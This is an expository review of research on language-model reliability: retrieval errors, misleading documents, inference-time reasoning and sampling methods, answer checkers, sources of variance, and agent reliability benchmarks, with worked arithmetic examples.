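The search methods lost accuracy for different reasons. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query. When Handa and Azad turned the question into a list, BM25's top five results contained only 18.6% of the necessary passages, down from 45.6%. Splitting the question then helped, because the software could search several times. HippoRAG first uses a language model to pick out the names in the query, so the change in wording made little difference, but splitting the question lowered its score.

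Better search would not solve the whole problem. When Handa and Azad compared cases in which the software had found every necessary passage for both the full question and the split one, the split version still scored 11.6 points lower. As in the tests with long inputs, the model had the right text but often failed to use it.

Across all seven methods, splitting the question lowered the average score by 5.1 points, or 11.7%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest scores but lost 5.4 points. Google's Gemma 4 31B lost only 0.7. Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.1 points above Gemma on full questions but about the same as Gemma on split ones. Even Gemma became less consistent, with the gap between its good and bad runs nearly doubling.

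Restating the whole request eliminated the loss for search methods that first extract names or keywords and reduced it for the others. Restating helped more here than in the tests without retrieval, probably because it improved the search query as well as the prompt. These losses are smaller than those Laban and colleagues found, but the tasks and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison.

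### What misleading documents do

Retrieval can also introduce errors. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) compared answers to the same questions with no document, a correct document and a misleading one. The study used three open models of 7 to 12 billion weights and sampled 15 answers to each question under each condition. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the misleading documents, which were plausible but false.

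Without a document, the share of correct answers varied widely between questions. With a document, the models became more consistent. They answered many questions correctly in nearly every sample when the document was correct, and many wrongly in nearly every sample when it was misleading.

Zhou and colleagues looked closely at questions that a model got right in more than 60% of samples without a document and in fewer than 40% with a misleading one. The model evidently had the necessary knowledge in its weights, but the document overrode it. One would hope to see more uncertainty in such cases. To measure it, the researchers took the K highest token scores, a₁ to a_K, at each step and calculated

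uncertainty = K / Σₖ (aₖ + 1)

The models' measured uncertainty generally stayed low or fell when a misleading document led them to a wrong answer, so a filter that relied on this measure would miss many of the errors. But a fall doesn't always mean that the model has become surer of its choice, because adding the same amount to every token score lowers the measure without changing the tokens' probabilities.

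The prompt is a more serious limitation. When it included documents, it also instructed the model to answer only from them and to say "I don't know" if they did not contain enough information, so a model that repeated a falsehood from the document was following instructions. The results apply to services that use such instructions, which are common because they discourage made-up answers, but they don't show how often these models would rely on a false document if they were free to use their own knowledge.

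Whether retrieval helps overall depends on how much the model already knows. Let A be its accuracy without documents, C its accuracy with a correct document, and W its accuracy with a misleading one. If a share r of requests receives a correct document, a share m receives a misleading one, and the rest are unaffected, retrieval raises accuracy when

r × (C − A) > m × (A − W)

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly when given a correct document and 10% when given a misleading one. On obscure questions that it gets right 30% of the time without a document, a correct document adds 65 percentage points and a misleading one removes 20, so retrieval helps even if the search returns three misleading documents for every correct one. On familiar questions that it gets right 90% of the time, a correct document adds only 5 points and a misleading one removes 80. For retrieval to help on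 these questions, the search must return more than 16 correct documents for each misleading one. An operator might do best to search only when the model is unlikely to know the answer.

### Which answers the context can overturn

This calculation treats W as fixed, but some answers may be harder to overturn than others. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied this by following a question with an assertion of a different answer, repeated up to 1,000 times. The repetitions added no evidence. Some of the models' answers changed almost immediately, some only after many repetitions, and some never.

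Part of the reason is that a transformer combines information from earlier tokens as a weighted average. As a simplification, suppose the rest of the prompt has a total weight of 10 and each copy of the assertion has a weight of 1. After N copies, the assertion's share of the average is N/(10 + N), which is 9% after one copy, 50% after ten, 91% after a hundred and 99% after a thousand. The last 900 copies add only 8 points because the share cannot exceed 100%.

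Hu and colleagues prove that the model's scores for the next token also settle at a limit as the number of copies grows. The proof assumes an unlimited context window and a common method of encoding positions. The outcome then depends on the sign of

score of the asserted answer − score of the original answer

at that limit. If the difference is positive, enough repetition will change the answer. If it is negative, the original answer survives any sufficiently large number of repetitions. The sign depends on the model and the question, so the same false claim can overturn one answer and leave another alone.

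The researchers estimated this difference from the models' internal calculations and used it to predict whether repetition would replace a right answer with a wrong one. At 1,000 repetitions, the predictions were correct in 80% of cases on average across six models. The paper also gives F1 scores, which leave out correct predictions of "no change". Together, the two figures imply that such predictions made up at most about 6% of all cases in five of the six models. The test therefore provides little evidence that the method can identify answers that repetition would not change.

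The models were also small, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, and a sentence repeated 1,000 times is very different from a single persuasive document. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one false passage often led the model to answer wrongly a question it usually got right. A model may therefore give a wrong answer even when its weights contain the correct fact. How much a document changes a model's answer depends on the learned associations between the question and each possible answer, on how the model weighs text in its context, and on whether the prompt includes an instruction to trust the document.

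## Experiments that add computation or checks at inference

An operator who cannot change a model's weights can still let the model reason for longer, ask it the same question several times, or check its answers before users see them. Some of these methods have raised accuracy by tens of percentage points. All of them need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones, and their success depends heavily on how well it works.

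### Five methods and what they depend on

| Method | Procedure | What separates right answers from wrong ones |
|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | The model writes more intermediate steps before it answers | The model's own judgement as it writes |
| Majority voting | The model answers several times, and software returns the most common answer | The right answer being more common than any wrong one |
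| Best of several | The model answers several times, a verifier scores each answer, and software returns the one with the highest score | The verifier, often another model |
| Self-correction | The model reviews its finished answer and writes a new one | The model's judgement of its own answer |
| Ordinary code | A program compares the answer with a rule, a calculation or a database, then corrects or blocks it | The rule, calculation or database |

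*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that length itself does not improve an answer. Extra computation works best when it produces varied, relevant attempts and there is a reliable way to evaluate or combine them. Without that, it may only amplify mistakes.

These methods also differ in how much computation they use and how they fail. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), which released 1.4 million sampled attempts, therefore warns against treating them as interchangeable uses of the same compute budget.

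Budget forcing is a simple way to control how long a model reasons. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, software can stop the reasoning by inserting the marker that ends it, or prolong it by suppressing that marker and adding the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. The model s1-32B became more accurate when its reasoning was prolonged this way. But *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that accuracy rises at first, then falls as the output becomes repetitive. It also cites cases in which a model reached the right answer, checked it, and replaced it with a wrong one.

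Simple arithmetic shows when self-correction helps. If a model is right with probability p, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share b of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

(1 − p) × r − p × b

Suppose r is 30% and b is 10%. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 15 points and loses 5, for a net gain of 10. A model that starts at 80% gains 6 and loses 8, for a net loss of 2. The same values of r and b can therefore raise a weaker model's accuracy but lower a stronger model's.

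### What a higher reasoning effort adds

Many commercial models let users choose a reasoning effort, which makes it easy to vary computation while keeping the weights fixed. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. Each problem came in two equivalent versions. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original versions by 20.6 percentage points. Medium and high effort gave nearly perfect results on chains of up to 1,024 steps, but errors returned at 2,048:

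| Effort | Original version right | Equivalent version right | Matching answers to the two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 64.5% | 53.0% | 82.5% |
| High | 94.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

Answers were more accurate at high effort on both versions, but they matched less often. The match rate can be misleading, because a model that always gives the same reply matches every time. After correction for chance, agreement was 0.05 at low effort and 0.21 at high effort, where 0 means no better than chance.

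More reasoning adds little if the model lacks the information it needs. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested models on 85 visual problems. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning setting from none to "xhigh", the highest tested, multiplied the cost by almost 100 but increased its score only from 2.4% to 10.6% (from two problems to nine). Claude Fable 5's score did not improve when its cost rose 31-fold. According to the paper, the models fail to extract the right evidence from the image, so they have nothing useful to reason about.

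The benefit of more reasoning also depends on training. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests scientific judgement, preregistered a test of reasoning effort on 66 new tasks. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning. Gemma, Muse and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 scored low despite reasoning at length.

One possible reason is that some models allocate their reasoning better. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block automated programs. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much reasoning on the hardest quarter of tasks as on the easiest. The ratio was at most 1.07 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, which were weaker at the task. This is a correlation across a few models, so greater ability may cause better allocation rather than the reverse.

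### Using inference in place of a larger model

In 2024, Snell and colleagues compared two ways to spend computation: training a larger model, or letting a smaller one do more work on each question. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises their result as showing that extra inference can be the better choice for some reasoning tasks, and that a smaller model can sometimes match a larger one. It gives the approximate relationship

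accuracy ≈ a × log(tokens) + b

where a and b depend on the task. Under this rule, each doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points. *Exstill* (2026) gives figures for GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model, on its developer's coding benchmark: 31.4% with about 50,000 output tokens per task, and 34.5% with about 75,000. If the rule held, a score near 40% would take about 150,000.

The rule cannot hold indefinitely, since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and gains often stop before that. *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) compared 19 models and found that accuracy levelled off sooner on easy benchmarks than on hard ones. Extra computation did not help models solve problems that were too complex for them.

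Whether better training or extra inference is cheaper depends on how many requests the service handles. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a developer pays for training once but pays for extra inference on every request. If better training cost $10 million and longer reasoning gave the same improvement for one cent per request, training would be cheaper after a billion requests.

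Better weights can also reduce the computation each answer needs. According to *Exstill*, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched Claude Sonnet 4.5's best score on a software-repair benchmark with 76% fewer output tokens. Developers can plan training and inference together. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that if a model will answer each question many times, it makes sense to train it on more data than would normally be efficient for its size.

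### Better sampling compared with further training

Reinforcement learning is a common way to improve a model's reasoning. In GRPO, a widely used version, the model writes several answers to each training problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested whether a better way of sampling could give similar results without changing the weights.

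Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete answer to a power α and samples in proportion to the result. Lowering the temperature does something similar, but one token at a time. Suppose one complete answer starts with token A and has a probability of 0.44, while two start with token B and have a probability of 0.28 each. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities, 0.44 and 0.56, and so picks A only 38% of the time. Power sampling with α = 2 squares the probabilities of the three complete answers and picks A 55% of the time. It favours a first token that leads to one highly probable answer over one that leads to several less probable answers.

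No computer can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The software picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there.
3. The software decides at random whether to keep the new text, with the probability given below.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds the next block, and the process repeats.

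The probability of keeping the new text is

min(1, [P(new)^α × Q(old | new)] / [P(old)^α × Q(new | old)])

P is the probability the original model assigns to a text, and Q is the probability of proposing one text when starting from the other. The method needs no answer key because it uses the model's own probabilities to score answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers with α = 4. Both models are small and had been trained with GRPO on mathematics problems.

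| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | Phi-3.5-mini: MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| GRPO training | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

For the Qwen model, power sampling recovered most of the gain from training on mathematics and did slightly better than the trained model on programming, which the training had not covered. Low temperature alone accounted for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained on MATH500. Most of the temperature experiments on instruction-tuned models found much smaller effects on accuracy, so this result may apply mainly to models that have had little further training.

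Power sampling's largest advantage over GRPO, 59.8 points for Phi on HumanEval, is weak evidence for the method because the GRPO training run went badly. Training had barely improved Phi's mathematics and had lowered its programming score.

Power sampling generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du estimate that processing a set of problems this way takes about as much computation as one pass of GRPO training over a set of the same size, but an operator would have to repeat the extra sampling for every new request. Later work has tried to reduce the computation. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), for example, uses the model's uncertainty to guide sampling.

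### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

If sampling can recover much of what training adds, the original model may already have had the ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They gave each model up to about 1,024 attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

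The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt success on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

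As a simplified example, suppose one model solves each problem on 5% of attempts, while another solves half the problems on 90% of attempts and never solves the rest. The first has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@256 of almost 100%. The second has a pass@1 of 45% and a pass@256 of 50%. Someone who asks once is far better off with the second model, even though it can solve fewer problems.

Lucky guesses could have inflated the mathematics results, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a school mathematics benchmark, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

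In these experiments, the original model's solve rate with 256 attempts was over 40 percentage points higher than the trained models' rate with one. An operator could obtain that gain only with a perfect checker, and a user who asks an open mathematics question does not have one.

Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model's existing abilities easier to sample but doesn't add new ones. Their evidence supports this for the training methods and models they tested, most of which had 7 to 32 billion weights. They leave open whether much more training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond its original abilities. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written reasoning, added new abilities in the 2025 experiments,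 where the distilled model outperformed the original at every number of attempts.

Newer models make the comparison harder to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that recent base models can solve difficult problems without examples in the prompt, although few attempts succeed. But pretraining can now include a stage devoted to reasoning, as it did for the AliceAI model, so an ability found in a base model may come from training that developers used to do after pretraining.

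The dispute matters less for reliability than for theories of learning. A model whose success rate on a single attempt rises from 26% to 43% is more reliable for someone who makes only one attempt, whether or not it has learned anything new.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks designed to find cases in which more reasoning worsens performance. In the simplest task, the user has an apple and an orange, and the model has to count the fruits. The prompt also contains irrelevant computer code or statements about probability, but the answer is always two.

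The researchers varied the length of reasoning by requesting different amounts, and separately by sampling five answers to each question without requesting a length and comparing the shortest with the longest. When questions included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew, under both methods. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only when the researchers didn't request a length. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and with irrelevant code it improved when they requested more reasoning.

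Requesting different amounts of reasoning gives better evidence of cause than comparing five natural answers, because the longest answer may come from an attempt that had already gone wrong and took longer to finish. This matters for the logic puzzles, where longer natural answers were clearly worse but requesting more reasoning gave mixed results.

Another task, predicting students' grades from facts such as hours of study, sleep and stress, helps explain the errors. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Adding examples of other students with their real grades largely corrected this, because the examples showed which facts mattered and the model no longer had to rely on plausible guesses.

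Gema and colleagues did not find the same decline on ordinary arithmetic benchmarks. Their results show that longer reasoning can cause errors, but not how often it does so in normal use.

Later experiments suggest that the problem has not disappeared:

- *Lost in the Noise* (2026) compared the lengths of five natural answers on several benchmarks. Without distracting text, longer answers were better on some benchmarks and worse on others. With it, they were worse on every benchmark and for every model tested. The same doubt about cause applies.
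- *CaveBench* (2026) changed the effort setting directly on 200 visual physics questions, each with six steps. Higher effort raised the share that Sol, an OpenAI model, got entirely right from 59.5% to 74.0%, but lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%.

These results show that an operator cannot assume the highest setting is the most accurate. The tasks differ from those in the 2025 experiment, so they leave open whether the newest models still miscount an apple and an orange.

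Training can change how longer reasoning affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning sharply reduced the accuracy of an untrained audio model. After training that rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for inefficient reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

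### Why gains often fail to carry over

Jerge and Evans (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Inference-Time Methods for Improving LLM Reliability*, found that researchers had tested inference-time methods on many different models and benchmarks, which made the results hard to compare. In Jerge and Evans's own tests of several methods, the gains varied widely between tasks, and methods that substantially improved weaker models often failed to improve better ones.

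*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which tests how well models choose the right meaning of an English word, shows a similar pattern. More reasoning raised GPT-5 Nano's score from 77.0% to 84.3%, but GPT-5.5's only from 95.0% to 95.6%. Grok 4.3's score barely changed, from 93.1% to 92.9%. The stronger models had fewer errors to correct, but that does not explain the whole difference, because more reasoning removed about a third of GPT-5 Nano's errors and only about an eighth of GPT-5.5's. Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may also reflect mistakes in the benchmark's labels, which more reasoning could not fix.

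Stronger models can benefit more from extra reasoning than weaker ones. In *SciResearch-Eval*, the newer Claude models gained much more from it than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A plausible explanation is that a strong model gains little on a test it has almost mastered, but makes better use of extra steps than a weaker model on a hard test. An operator therefore needs to measure the gain again after changing the model or the task.

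### Correcting an answer and withholding it

Ordinary code can be a very good checker when the right answer follows from a rule. Levelbrook's *Never Trust the Model's Answer Key* (2026) describes software that uses a model to write physics questions. In one example, an object starts at 18 metres per second and accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for 11 seconds. The model may supply the wrong answer to its own question, so the software takes only the numbers from the model and calculates the answer itself:

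final speed = 18 + 3 × 11 = 51 metres per second

distance = 18 × 11 + ½ × 3 × 11² = 379.5 metres

If the model left out the ½, its answer key would give 561 metres, and the system would mark correct answers wrong. The calculation prevents that error, but it would not detect a question whose wording did not match its numbers.

Code can also repair part of an answer. The blog post *the correctness sandwich* (2026) describes research at William & Mary on programs in which a model had called functions that do not exist. A checker compared each function call with a list built from the real software library. It raised no false alarms and automatically corrected 77% of the invented calls. A program can pass this check and still do the wrong thing, because the list shows only which functions exist and how to call them.

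Many other checks can only withhold a doubtful answer, not supply a better one. In November 2026, InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* reported a benchmark of six reliability layers in software that extracts records. Voting and self-correction only identified doubtful records to withhold and did not recover lost accuracy. Checks by ordinary code did better than paid models. The first extraction step limited how many good records the system could produce.

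Here, accuracy is the share of released answers that are right, and yield is the share of all requests that receive a right answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 records right. One hypothetical layer withholds 16 of the wrong records and, by mistake, 8 of the right ones. Another corrects 12 of the wrong records and withholds nothing.

| System | Right and released | Wrong and released | Withheld | Accuracy | Yield |
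|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| Withholding layer | 72 | 4 | 24 | 95% | 72% |
| Correcting layer | 92 | 8 | 0 | 92% | 92% |

The withholding layer has the highest accuracy but delivers fewer right answers than the model alone. It may still be the best choice if a wrong record is dangerous and a person can handle the 24 it withholds. If nobody can, users receive no answer to almost a quarter of their requests. A correcting layer is better when a missing answer is nearly as bad as a wrong one, but it requires a source of right answers, such as a calculation or a database.

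## Comparisons of models trained in different ways

Experiments with fixed weights show how much an operator can change a model's reliability at inference. To measure the effect of training, researchers give different models the same tasks under similar conditions. Most of these comparisons use finished products that differ in size, data, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning at once, so they can show that one model is more reliable than another but rarely why. Comparing models that differ in only one stage of training gives better evidence of the cause, as does comparing copies of one model trained on different data.

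### How much depends on the model, the prompt and chance

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) ran each of ten prompts 100 times on each of 12 models. Every prompt asked for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard kind of creativity test. Software scored the originality of each idea from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas in each answer.

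They then fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical method that splits each score into parts:

Yₘₚᵣ = μ + αₘ + βₚ + (αβ)ₘₚ + εₘₚᵣ

Y is the score of model m on prompt p in run r, and μ is the overall average. The next two terms are the effects of the model and the prompt, (αβ) is their interaction, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. The method treats each effect as a random draw from its own distribution and estimates the variance of that distribution. The model's share of the total variance is its variance divided by the sum of all four variances.

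The interaction is the difference between the actual average for a model with a given prompt and the average predicted by adding their separate effects. Suppose the overall average is 3.2, one model averages 3.5 and one prompt averages 3.4. The model adds 0.3 and the prompt adds 0.2, so the predicted average for that model with that prompt is 3.7. If the actual average is 4.0, the interaction is 0.3.

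| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repetition of the same request | 10.6% | 33.7% |

The choice of prompt affected originality almost as much as the choice of model did. It had very little effect on the number of ideas, probably because no prompt asked for a particular number. The number of ideas varied a lot between runs of the same request, with a typical spread about four-fifths of that between models, so someone who ran each model once could easily rank two of them wrongly on this measure.

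These shares depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. Four of the ten prompts made only small changes to the basic one, such as new phrasing or spelling errors, and gave about the same originality. Most of the prompt's share came from prompts that pushed for unusual ideas, for example by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. Ten paraphrases of the basic prompt would have given the prompt a much smaller share. The published margins of error, which are under one percentage point for originality, do not account for this, because Haase and colleagues calculated them by resampling the runs while keeping the same 12 models and ten prompts.

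The model's share also includes effects other than training. Each model ran with its provider's default settings, so differences in temperature, hidden system prompts and serving software count as differences between models. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) varied the sampling method within each of four small, older models that wrote stories. The sampling method accounted for 39% to 72% of the variance in story diversity, depending on the model, and differences between the writing prompts accounted for the rest. Some of the model's apparent effect in the plastic-bottle test may therefore come from settings that an operator could change.

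Rankings changed with the prompt, as they did in Brittlebench. Gemini 3 Pro came first or second for originality with every prompt, while Grok 4.1 came first with the "most creative person" prompt but as low as eleventh with others.

None of these figures is a failure rate. Gemini 3 Pro's ideas were the most original, but it gave only about 14 per answer, while GPT-5.1 gave more than 150. Whether either count is a failure depends on how many ideas the task requires. An operator who needed at least 50 would count most of Gemini's answers as failures, and the shares of variance in that pass-or-fail result could be very different.

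The shares also change with the task. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked 12 models ten questions from international surveys of values. For each model and question they calculated

(spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models

where each spread is a standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases, and GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. In those cases a single answer says little about how a model differs from the others. Adding the two spreads overstates their combined effect if they are independent, since two spreads of 0.6 would combine to about 0.85 and not 1.2. Some of the 49 cases would therefore drop below 1 with the usual formula. On the other hand, the test could not fully measure variation between runs for the commercial models, which would make their ratios too low.

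### Following ten versions of an instruction

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, used a measure closer to a failure rate. They started with 541 instructions that a program can check, such as a request for a blog post of at least 400 words, and wrote nine variations of each. Three variations reworded the instruction, three added a compatible requirement, and three changed a detail, for example by asking for "around 450 words" instead. Their measure, reliable@10, is the share of the 541 instructions for which a model satisfies both the original and all nine variations. The program checks only requirements such as length and format, so a dull or inaccurate blog post can pass.

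The researchers tested 46 models. GPT-5 did best, passing 95.9% of the original instructions and all ten versions of 78.4% of them. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, passed 58.0% of the originals but all ten versions of only 22.2%. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time. The actual rate of 78.4% is higher, so its failures tend to fall on the same instructions.

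Models with higher accuracy on the original instructions did not always have higher reliable@10. Google's Gemma 3 27B passed 84.3% of the originals and passed all ten versions for 61.6% of the instructions. Another open model passed more of the originals (87.6%) but passed all ten versions for only 57.1% of the instructions.

Larger models generally did better, but size explained only part of the differences. The tested versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both have 70 billion weights, yet reliable@10 was 57.1% for Llama 3.1 and 71.0% for Llama 3.3. This is the experiment's clearest evidence that training can improve reliability without a larger model. It does not show which change in training was responsible, or whether the gain extends beyond instructions about length and format.

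With extra computation at inference, a small model could outperform a much larger one. When Qwen3-4B gave three answers to each prompt and passed if any of them satisfied the instruction, it scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B did with one answer. This gain requires a checker to identify a passing answer, and a checker is easy to write for a word limit but not for most other requests.

### Which parts of reliability have improved

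Newer agents are more accurate than older ones, but they have improved unevenly in other respects. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

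Each agent attempted every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics cover | How the researchers tested it | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, cost | Five identical runs | Little |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Tool errors at a rate of 20%, new formats, five paraphrases | Most models already near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
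| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The model rated its own confidence from 0 to 100 after each task | Calibration clearly better; discrimination mixed |
| Safety | Share of tasks without a rule violation, severity of violations | GPT-4o read the records of the runs | Fewer violations |

Discrimination is the chance that a model gives a higher confidence rating to a task it completed than to one it failed. A model that completes 70% of its tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't show which tasks it failed. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. Here it is 1 minus the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

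The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Safety is kept separate because an average could hide rare but severe harm. The overall score rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA.

Consistency improved least. Agents that completed a task on one attempt often failed it on another. They tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and on GAIA the amount of computation they used also varied a lot.

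On τ-bench, every model was still severely overconfident, and only the newer Claude models showed even modest improvement. For most models, the confidence ratings were no better than chance at identifying successful runs, so an operator could not use them to decide which cases to send to a person.

Newer models also broke fewer rules in the customer-service tasks. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

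Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. They used two benchmarks and only one harness for each, and another harness might have given different results. A language model judged safety, and it can make mistakes. They also ran the agents at a temperature of zero, which may overstate the reliability of agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy. The comparison has another weakness as evidence about training, because newer models differ from older ones in almost every way.

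### Why smaller models can be as consistent

Larger models in this study were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs.

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Suppose a small model completes each task on 10% of attempts, a medium one on 50% and a large one on 90%. Their consistency scores, (2p − 1)², are 0.64, 0 and 0.64. A model that improves from 10% to 50% therefore scores much lower on consistency even though it fails less often. Estimating the score from only five runs also tends to inflate it. A model with a 50% chance of success on each attempt would average 0.2 instead of 0, because five attempts can't give a success rate of exactly 50%.

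Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at the same question from the side of errors. They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter of its answers around that average. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For a task that a model either passes or fails, with a chance p of passing, the bias term is (1 − p)², the variance is p(1 − p), and the two add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Three hypothetical models show how the share behaves:

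| Model | Failure rate | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|
| Passes every task on 90% of attempts | 10% | 90% |
| Always passes 90% of tasks, always fails the rest | 10% | 0% |
| Passes every task on 10% of attempts | 90% | 10% |

The first two models fail equally often, but voting would help only the first. The first and third have the same variance, 0.09. Variance makes up a larger share of the first model's error only because that model has so little bias, so this share can rise even when a model improves greatly.

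Researchers tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion weights, usually with at least 30 answers to each question. Larger models had lower error at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, random error also made up a smaller share of the remaining error in larger models. On the hardest questions, random error seems to have fallen more slowly than systematic error, so its share rose, although this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small transformers of various sizes to imitate a mathematical optimisation procedure. Systematic error again fell much faster than random error as size increased.

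If this pattern holds more widely, larger models will still make errors on hard tasks, but repeated sampling can reduce them. In a test with OpenAI's o4-mini on GPQA, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers and did not affect bias. An agent that has already sent a payment or deleted a file can't average its attempts. Hägele and colleagues measured bias only on tasks with a clear right answer and did not test what causes the trends.

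### What reasoning training adds

In the agent tests, reasoning models were generally more reliable than others, but their advantage was smaller in reliability than in accuracy. They were not significantly more predictable on GAIA or more consistent on τ-bench. This comparison mixes the effects of training with those of an inference-time setting, because GPT-5.2 appears in both groups, once with medium reasoning and once without reasoning.

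Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B allows a closer comparison because it comes in an ordinary version and a "thinking" version. In the plastic-bottle test, the thinking version gave 38% fewer ideas but scored 3.4% higher for originality, a small gain of 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Asking models in the prompt to think step by step did not significantly improve originality, so in this case the instruction did not reproduce the gain from training.

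Models can also follow instructions reliably without reasoning training. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, had the highest reliable@10 of the 26 open models that Dong and colleagues tested.

Errors were more random when reasoning was longer. Hägele and colleagues split the answers to each question at the median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but variance made up more of the error in the longer half. However, giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly lowered the random share of error for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. As in the comparisons by Gema and colleagues, a long answer may be a sign of trouble rather than its cause.

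### Whether greater capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a model that completes every task is also perfectly consistent, and that it can be perfectly calibrated by always stating complete confidence. But they reply that current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and that researchers keep designing harder ones.

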